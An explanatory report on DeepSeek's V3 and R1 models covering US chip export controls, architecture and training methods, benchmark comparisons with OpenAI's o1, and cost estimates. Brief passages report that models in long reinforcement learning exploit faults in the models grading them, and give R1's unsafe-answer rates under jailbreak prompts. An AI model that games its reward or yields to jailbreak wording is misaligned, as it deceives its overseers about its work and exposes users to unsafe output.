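# DeepSeek R1 and the dispute over the US lead in AI

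## US chip controls, DeepSeek and reasoning models before January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an artificial intelligence (AI) model that scored close to o1, which the US company OpenAI had released about six weeks earlier. DeepSeek had already reported that it trained V3, the model underneath R1, for $5.6 million. Technology shares fell after R1's release, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributed the fall to that figure and R1's low price. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in value in one day, the largest such loss for any US company, according to Fortune (2025).

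People immediately disagreed about what R1 meant. The United States had spent more than two years restricting China's access to advanced chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the restrictions might be speeding up China's progress, because the shortage of chips had forced its engineers to be efficient. Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, considered R1 about what he would expect from a company several months behind, and saw it as a reason to tighten the controls.

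### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and o1

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, the developer runs the model over very large amounts of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce its prediction errors. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. According to Brookings, much of the US industry assumed that more computing power is always better. A government that shares this assumption and wants to slow a rival will try to restrict the rival's access to chips.

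Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The developer gives the model problems to solve and adjusts it to make answers that earn a reward more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can often check whether a solution is correct.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a model it had trained with large-scale RL. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the model learned to write out a long chain of thought before answering, in which it breaks a problem into steps, catches mistakes and tries another approach when the first one fails. Such models are now called reasoning models. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong US high school students, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, the preview solved about 45% and the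 finished o1 74%. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. On some ordinary writing tasks, however, human raters did not prefer the preview to GPT-4o.

o1's accuracy rose with both the amount of RL and the time it spent reasoning about each question. Its AIME score rose from 74% to 83% when OpenAI had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. More computation at the time of answering could therefore achieve some of the gains that had previously required more training. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, but did not specify them, so it was unclear how much a chip shortage would hinder a country developing this kind of model.

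The full o1 followed on 5 December 2024. VentureBeat (2024) reported that it handled complex tasks better and could now reason about images, and that a $200-a-month subscription offered unlimited use.

OpenAI showed users a summary written by the model instead of the raw chain of thought, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. The concern makes sense because competitors could use the raw text for distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to another model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A full chain of thought is more useful for this than an answer alone because it records the method as well as the result.

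Customers could use o1 only through OpenAI's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw the model once copies are in circulation. Meta in the United States and Mistral in France had released open-weight models before DeepSeek did.

### The chip controls, October 2022 to January 2025

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the export controls of the following month as the main way of pursuing that aim. Nvidia's strongest chips at the time were the A100 and its successor, the H100, which was the full version of the Hopper-generation chip. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls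 and China* (2025) lists the chips that each rule covered and the substitutes that Nvidia then designed for China.

| Rule | Main new restrictions | Nvidia AI chips that China could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both high computing power and fast links (A100, H100); chipmaking equipment | A800; H800 from March 2023 |
| October 2023 | Chips above a limit on computing power or on power per unit of area (A800, H800 and others) | H20, L20, L2 |
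| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory; more chipmaking equipment; 140 more companies and organisations on the restricted list | H20, L20, L2 |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips, with limits for most countries | H20, L20, L2 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, wrote the rules and announced the first of them on 7 October 2022. It cited military concerns, including weapons of mass destruction and faster battlefield planning, as well as human rights abuses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The restrictions covered both finished chips and the machinery for making them, so that China could not simply make the chips it could no longer import.

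The rule banned a finished chip only if it combined great computing power with a high rate of data transfer to other chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. CSIS puts the transfer limit at 600 gigabytes per second. Transfer rates matter because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results and sit idle while they wait for data.

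The 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded its limits on both computing power and link speed, so Nvidia lowered the H800's link speed and left its computing power alone. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, describes the H800 as the same Hopper design as the H100 with its link bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. CSIS gives the reduced figure as 300, but DeepSeek is the more reliable source because it trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed at very high-precision arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models. A single H800 therefore did the calculations for AI training as fast as an H100. It was slower when chips had to exchange data, though software that schedules the transfers well can recover part of the lost speed. CSIS considers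 the emphasis on link speed one of the 2022 rule's mistakes.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, stopped using the speed of links between chips as a test for export restrictions. It kept the limit on computing power and added one on "performance density", meaning computing power relative to the area of the chip, to stop designers from avoiding the first limit with smaller chips. It also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the rule covered the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. The company expected a 30-day grace period, but on 24 October it disclosed that the ban on its main AI chips applied immediately (Fortune, 2023). By then the H800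 had been on open sale to China for about seven months.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned Nvidia against another redesign that would still let China do AI: "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia nonetheless brought out the H20, a Hopper chip with far less computing power. It was poor for pretraining but good for running a finished model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the H20 has more memory than the H100 and moves data in and out of that memory faster. This mattered more after o1, because reasoning models do much of their computing while they answer, and RL requires a model to produce enormous numbers of answers.

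The US rules of 2 December 2024 barred sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. This memory is stacked in layers beside the processor and delivers data many times faster than ordinary memory, which matters because a processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. Very few companies can make it, and CSIS reports that the best AI chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, still depended on supplies from Samsung. Nvidia could continue selling China its H20 chip, which already had the memory built in, until the US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that exports would need a licence.

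The export controls did not affect chips already in China. Buyers had time to stock up between the first rumours of a rule and its introduction. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Chinese antitrust ruling also helped them, because since 2020 it had required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply at once. Smugglers brought in chips too, and Chinese firms could rent computing time in other countries without importing any.

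The last Biden rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, announced on 13 January 2025, targeted smuggling and remote access. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips freely. Most other countries needed licences and faced a cap on the total computing power that a company could install there, with easier terms for data centres that the US government had approved in advance. The US would normally refuse licences for China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not open-weight ones. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month.

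### DeepSeek's origins

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer experimented with clusters of thousands of chips before buying 10,000 A100s in 2021, the year before the first controls. In May 2023 it set up DeepSeek as a separate company to pursue AI for its own sake. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself because outside investors saw no business model, and the two companies continued to share staff and computers. DeepSeek recruited only within China, often straight from universities, and in some job advertisements it promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips. It had about 150 employees in January 2025.

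High-Flyer acquired its A100s before the United States restricted their export to China. DeepSeek started two months after Nvidia announced the H800 and about five months before the United States banned its sale to China. A Chinese company with money and foresight could therefore have bought a large stock of good chips legally, but how many DeepSeek had, and whether it obtained all of them legally, is disputed.

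In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, an open-weight model designed to use less computation and memory. V2 is a mixture of experts, meaning that the network contains many specialised parts and each token passes through only a few of them. It uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for any one token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V2 took 155 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses all its parameters for every token. V2 therefore needed about two-fifths of the computation per token, despite being more than three times as large. It also introduced a way to compress the data a model stores about text it has already processed, which according to Patel and colleagues cut the memory needed for that data by about 93% and made the model much cheaper to run.

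### The US lead as it looked before R1

V2 got little attention from the American public. Patel and colleagues complained that they had been writing about DeepSeek for months and few people had cared. In Washington the common view was that the United States was ahead and had to work to stay there. In November 2024, according to GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence before China did. Raimondo was more confident when she presented the diffusion rule in January. "The US leads the world in AI now," she told reporters, adding that it also led in chip design (Fortune 2025). The next day GZERO Media (2025) described China as "forging ahead even without access to the top chips" and cited a recent DeepSeek release as its example.

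None of these statements includes an estimate of how far ahead the United States was. Raimondo was defending a policy and the commission was arguing for a programme, and neither purpose required one.

Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, made the fullest public case for the controls in those weeks. Their article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger 2025), appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 January 2025, two weeks before R1. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering. They argued that whichever countries built such systems first would gain a strategic advantage, and that a lead over the next four years would count for decades because progress in AI compounds.

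They held that the controls were already working, citing the head of a leading Chinese AI company, who had recently named the chip embargo as his main obstacle. They thought the weak point was third countries, where Chinese shell companies could set up data centres full of US chips. They wanted such countries to get the chips only if they met verifiable security conditions and the hardware was tracked, and they wanted the largest data centres to stay in the United States and among its closest partners.

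Amodei and Pottinger answered the objection that buyers would turn to Chinese chips by arguing that Huawei's were substantially worse and that China seemed unable to make enough even for itself, since there was no significant cluster of them abroad. They said the restrictions on chipmaking equipment would keep China's chips worse and scarce for years. They quoted the head of the Dutch company ASML, the largest maker of such equipment, who expected China to "lag 10 to 15 years behind the West" in making high-end chips.

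The evidence that the controls affected Chinese AI is weaker than the evidence about chips. One executive's complaint shows that the embargo hurt, but gives little indication of how many months it delayed him. A 10-year lag in making chips causes a lag in AI only to the extent that China cannot get foreign chips and cannot do more with the ones it has. Amodei and Pottinger had a plan for the supply of foreign chips, but did not discuss how far Chinese engineers might get with fewer of them.

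## How DeepSeek built V3 and R1, and how they compared with US models

Before Amodei and Pottinger's article appeared, DeepSeek had published evidence of how far engineers could get with fewer and weaker chips. It released V3 in December 2024 with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes how the company trained a very large model on H800s. R1, released the following January, has the same architecture as V3 and starts from the same pretrained network, V3-Base.

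### V3's architecture

V3 keeps V2's mixture-of-experts design but is almost three times as large. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Of its 61 layers, 58 each contain 256 small networks called "routed experts", 8 of which process any given token, and one shared expert that processes every token. According to *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, the routed experts hold about 653 billion of the parameters.

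In each layer, a router scores every expert by how well a vector learned for that expert matches the token's current representation. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Training tends to leave all but a few experts unused, so the chips holding the others stand idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse at its real task. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bonus for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 40% to 46%. Most other benchmark scores also improved, though the score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, fell by a point.

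V3 also inherited V2's method of compressing the stored data about earlier text, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention. A language model generates one token at a time, using all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, each layer stores keys, which are used to calculate how relevant each earlier token is, and values, which hold the information used from that token. Each layer of V3 has 128 attention heads working in parallel, and each head needs a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers for every token. Standard attention would thus store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values for all the heads, and 64 more that encode the token's position. The total of 576 is about a 57th of the standard amount. At two bytes per number, the stored data for a 10,000-token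 conversation takes up about 0.7 gigabytes instead of 40.

A chip can therefore serve many more conversations at once, which is especially useful for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. The drawback is extra arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that in V3, looking back at earlier tokens takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a conversation reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

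DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. When V3 generates text, it can use the second prediction as a draft and check it in the next step. DeepSeek found that 85% to 90% of these drafts were right, which let V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

### Training on H800s

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. DeepSeek did most of these multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. But eight bits cover only a narrow range. If a whole table shares one scale, a single very large number makes the scale so coarse that the small numbers lose their detail. DeepSeek therefore gave a separate scale to every group of 128 intermediate results and every 128-by-128 block of parameters, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own group.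 Its engineers also found that the H800 kept too few digits when adding up long series of 8-bit products, which produced errors of almost 2% in one test. They moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision throughout. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

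DeepSeek presents V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues write that leading US developers had been using 8-bit training for some time. Both claims can be true if DeepSeek was the first to publish, since US companies disclose little about how they train their best models.

The slow links were a harder problem. DeepSeek's chips sat in machines of eight, and by its figures, each could exchange 160 gigabytes per second with chips in the same machine but only 50 with chips elsewhere. Each layer's experts were spread across 64 chips in eight machines, so almost every token had to travel to other chips and back in layer after layer. DeepSeek estimates that without countermeasures, communication would have taken about as long as computation. In a pessimistic case where all the traffic used the slower links, Epoch AI calculated that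 sending tokens to their experts would have taken more than 11 days, and all the communication together could have taken longer than the entire 55-day pretraining run.

DeepSeek limited the router to experts in at most four machines per token. A token crosses the slow links between machines once for each machine, and faster links within the machine then pass it to the right chips. A scheduling method called DualPipe feeds batches of text through the layers from both ends at once, so a chip can compute on one batch while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units in each H800 to manage the traffic. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training. This common technique splits single multiplications across several chips and depends on the links within a machine, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with the US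 rules.

Even after all this work, moving data still occupied those 20 units, about 15% of each chip. The export rules were only partly responsible, because they had slowed the links inside each machine, and much of the difficulty was in moving data between machines. Epoch AI estimates that the pretraining run used about 23% of the chips' theoretical computing capacity, which it calls unspectacular and attributes to the difficulty of training such a sparse model.

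### V3 against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, and then fine-tuned it into a chat model. In DeepSeek's own tests, the chat model roughly matched the best US models that did not reason at length. It scored 76% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 73% for GPT-4o and 78% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was far ahead in mathematics, scoring 39% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 16% for Claude. Claude was better than DeepSeek's model at fixing real software bugs (51% against 42%), and GPT-4o was better than DeepSeek's model at answering short factual questions (38% against 25%).

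V3's lead in mathematics came partly from R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 chat model on solutions to mathematics, programming and logic problems that an internal R1 model had written. Patel and colleagues object to comparing V3 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. They argue that methods improve so fast that it was no surprise to see a cheaper model match it seven months later. The Claude model in the comparison, however, dated from October.

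### R1-Zero and group relative policy optimization

Before building R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues tested whether V3-Base could learn to reason through RL alone, without first imitating worked solutions (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). They called the resulting model R1-Zero.

The most common RL method for language models trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict what reward an answer will earn. The prediction gives a standard for judging whether the actual answer was better or worse than expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in earlier work, needs no second model because it compares several answers to the same question with one another. One training step for R1-Zero went as follows:

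1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A fixed instruction told it to write out its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers.
2. A program scored every answer by rule. It compared the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran a piece of code against a set of tests. It gave a further reward for using the markers correctly, and ignored the content of the reasoning.
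3. The program normalised the scores within each group of 16.
4. The training software adjusted the parameters so that the tokens in above-average answers became more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. A cap limited how far one update could push these probabilities. A penalty also kept the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the current model every 400 steps.

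For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the normalised reward of answer i, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each correct one would have got only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success thus has a stronger effect than a routine one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a model that already solves some hard problems some of the time.

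Guo and colleagues scored answers with fixed rules because a large model in long RL training tends to find and exploit the faults of any model that grades it. This restricted R1-Zero to tasks with checkable answers, so they left out mathematical proofs. They also tested GRPO against the older method on a small model. The older method did considerably worse at its default settings but came close after careful tuning, so GRPO's advantage is mostly that it saves memory and tuning effort.

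R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer without any instruction to do so, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000, which the researchers describe as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. But they doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the new limit may explain some of the change. V3-Base's pretraining data also contained a great deal of written-out reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that RL without worked examples can greatly strengthen reasoning in a model whose pretraining already included them.

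### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. The model was also poor at writing and general conversation. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages, using R1-Zero mainly as a source of data.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on "cold-start" data, a few thousand examples of clear reasoning. R1-Zero produced the raw solutions, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and legible. People rewrote some in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more following that pattern, and people checked the results. The model became better at following instructions, but its AIME score was only 59%, well below R1-Zero's 78%. A round of RL like R1-Zero's raised it to 74%. This round also rewarded the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less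 accurate.

For the third stage, DeepSeek had this model answer many more questions several times each and kept only the correct answers, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions, then started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the combined set of roughly 800,000. The largest gain was on a code-editing test, where the score rose from 26% to 45%.

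The last stage was another round of RL, this time on all kinds of requests. Rules still scored the reasoning tasks, while separate models trained on preferences judged helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them with longer training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that such scores were usable only because the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust. On ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to open-ended requests, the score rose from 76% to 92%. The AIME score rose by less than two points, to 79.8%.

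The later stages therefore added little to R1-Zero's mathematics. R1-Zero even scored higher than the finished R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88% against 79%) and on graduate-level science questions (76% against 72%). But R1 was much better at programming and much more usable as a product.

### R1's scores against o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with o1-1217, a version of o1 dated 17 December 2024 that scored higher on the AIME than the version OpenAI had described in September. They gave scores for both models in eleven rows. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

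| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | **79.8** | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, easier | 90.2 | **97.3** | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 36.2 | **65.9** | 63.4 |
| Codeforces, percentile | Programming contests | 58.7 | 96.3 | **96.6** |
| Codeforces, rating | Programming contests | 1134 | 2029 | **2061** |
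| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.0 | **49.2** | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | **61.7** |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | **75.7** |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 | **91.8** |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 91.6 | **92.2** | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 | **47.0** |

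o1 was ahead in six of the eleven, or in five of ten if Codeforces counts once. Most of the differences are too small to matter. The 0.6 points on the AIME are worth less than one question. o1's clear wins were in factual knowledge, science and code editing, and R1 had no win of comparable size. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it was hard to get access to o1 from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested under different conditions. Developers also tend to publish the benchmarks that suit them, and for that reason Epoch AI thought o1 was probably somewhat better overall.

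Two later checks support the view that R1 and o1 were close. On the 2025 AIME, which could not have been in R1's training data, R1 solved 75% of the problems, o1 80% and V3 22%. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January, after a correction for length and formatting. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, a newsletter article published the day after the release, described R1 as a true replication of o1.

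DeepSeek left two recent US models out of the comparison. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 and published results well above those of o1 and R1, although customers could not yet use it. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, another reasoning model, a month before R1. Patel and colleagues point out that it was cheaper than R1, could take in longer texts and scored better on the only three benchmarks Google reported. Their accusation that DeepSeek also left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead goes too far, since DeepSeek printed six rows in which o1 was ahead. The omission of o3 matters more for the US lead, because R1 had caught up with the best model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI already had a better one.

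### Price, licence and distilled models

R1 was far cheaper to use than o1. DeepSeek charged $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output per million tokens, according to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025). OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, according to S&P Global. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. That many tokens would cost about 2 cents at DeepSeek's output price and about 53 cents at OpenAI's.

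Epoch AI attributes most of the 27-fold price difference to profit margins, which were large at OpenAI and very small at DeepSeek, so the ratio does not mean that R1 needed a 27th of the computation. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 was the most downloaded open-weight model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with 10.9 million downloads by September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper.

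The release also weakened DeepSeek's control over misuse. On DeepSeek's own set of safety questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25% of the time and o1 9%. When the questions included jailbreak instructions, worded to get round a model's safety training, the rates rose to 86% and 12%. The o1 figures include the effect of any filters OpenAI ran around the model. DeepSeek's online service also has a filter, which cut R1's rate under jailbreaks to 4%, but people who run the downloaded weights don't get that protection unless they build it themselves.

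Users of R1 could read its whole chain of thought, whereas OpenAI showed only a summary. The text sounds like a person thinking aloud, partly because DeepSeek chose a first-person style for the cold-start data after finding that users liked it. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may inspire unwarranted trust. Other developers could also use the full text for distillation.

DeepSeek itself fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from Meta's Llama series, on the 800,000 samples, without RL. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73% on the 2024 AIME. Even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 29%, three times GPT-4o's score, though it was well behind GPT-4o in science. Epoch AI infers that a modest number of reasoning examples can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

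### Why V3 may have been the larger advance

Epoch AI considers a good, cheap and fast base model to have been most of the difficulty in building R1, and Patel and colleagues credit most of the architectural advances to V3, although R1 drew the attention. DeepSeek's RL experiments support this view. When DeepSeek applied RL directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model reached 47% on the AIME, compared with 78% for R1-Zero, which started from V3-Base. The stronger model had more correct answers to learn from. R1's additional training also took only about a twentieth of the chip time V3 needed. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) counts six models that DeepSeek had released on V3's architecture by the middle of 2025.

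R1 nonetheless doubled V3's score on the AIME, and DeepSeek published the method in enough detail for others to try it, which OpenAI had not done. Patel and colleagues argue that DeepSeek caught up so fast because the approach was new, and RL on an existing model still gave large gains for little computation. They expected followers to take longer to catch up once the leading companies had learned to use much more computation for RL.

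## What V3 and R1 cost to train

Quoted costs for DeepSeek's models range from $294,000 to $1.6 billion. Most are defensible, but they measure different things. The low figures are final-run costs, which cover the chip time for the training run that produced the released model but not research, failed runs, staff or buying hardware. The high figures cover all the AI computers that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it.

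| Figure | What it counts | Source and date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Final training run of V3 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, December 2024 | DeepSeek's count of chip hours, at an assumed price |
| About $1 million | Turning V3-Base into R1 | Epoch AI, January 2025 | Calculation from published details, with a guessed batch size |
| $294,000 | Turning V3-Base into R1, including the R1-Zero run | *DeepSeek-R1*, revised version, September 2025 | DeepSeek's count of chip hours, at the same assumed price |
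| More than $500 million | AI chips bought over the years | Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | Unpublished model of chip supply |
| About $1.6 billion | All servers | Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | The same model |
| $944 million | Operating those servers | Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | The same model |

### DeepSeek's sum for V3

DeepSeek measured the work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pretraining took 2.664 million of them. A further stage, which taught the model to handle longer texts, took 119,000, and turning the result into a chat model took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives

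2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The sum multiplies a measured number of hours by an assumed hourly price. Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably never paid anyone this sum. The same run would have cost $2.8 million at $1 an hour and $8.4 million at $3, so the number of hours is a better basis for comparing V3 with other models. Buying the computers would have cost much more. Patel and colleagues' estimates imply about $32,000 for each chip with its share of a server, or roughly $65 million for the 2,048 H800s in the V3 cluster.

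DeepSeek stated the main exclusions in the same paragraph as the total. The total covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research or ablation experiments, in which developers train a model with and without some component to see whether it helps. These experiments can be expensive. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. The larger was about the size of V2. By Zhao and colleagues' figures for computation per token, one run of that model needed about 4% as much arithmetic as all of V3's pretraining, and the comparison required at least two runs. Patel and colleagues add that a team spent several months developing V2's method of compressing stored data.

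The sum also seems to leave out the internal R1 model that wrote reasoning examples for V3. DeepSeek put V3's entire post-training at 5,000 GPU-hours, whereas the R1-Zero run alone took about 101,000.

### How V3's figure became R1's

The first version of the R1 paper gave no training cost. DeepSeek had published a cost only for V3, and because R1 started from V3's pretrained network, people applied that figure to R1. Epoch AI observed that public discussion of R1 often confused pretraining with reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues described the "$6M" figure as the main headline of the week.

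The amount in the headlines was almost right. V3's cost without its chat training, plus the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1, comes to about $5.9 million. But the headlines omitted the exclusions, which made the cost of one successful run look like the cost of developing the model. Comparisons with other models were also distorted. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of the release, correctly assigned the $5.6 million to V3 but repeated the claim that this was a fiftieth of what comparable models cost. That would put the others at about $280 million each, well above the available estimates for models of V3's class.

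### Epoch AI's check

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the hours. Epoch AI tested this by estimating how much arithmetic the run required and comparing it with how much the chips could do in the reported hours. The arithmetic is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

For each token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. For V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives

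6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI rounds this to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It puts the H800's top speed with 8-bit numbers at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, 2,048 H800s could in theory do 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 55 days (about 4.75 million seconds), so the run used about 23% of their capacity.

If DeepSeek had reported far too few hours, this percentage would have been implausibly high. A quarter of the reported hours, for example, would have required the chips to run at about 90% of their theoretical maximum, which large training runs do not come near. Because 23% is modest, Epoch AI thought it was harder to explain why the run had been so expensive.

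Two of the inputs need correcting, but the conclusion still holds. Epoch AI assumed the slower of two versions of the H800, but DeepSeek used the faster one, which has a nominal speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at 250 billion FLOP per token, including the computation used to look back at earlier text, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With both corrections, the chips ran at about 19% of capacity.

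The check shows that the reported hours would have been enough for the run that DeepSeek described. It cannot rule out that DeepSeek trained less efficiently and used more hours than it reported. The check also depends on the number of training tokens, which only DeepSeek knows, whereas anyone can confirm the parameter count from the published files. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size.

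The doubters' best argument was that V3 seemed too good to have been trained with so little computation. Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to improved methods, since the Llama model lacked many of V3's design features, and thought better training data might also have contributed.

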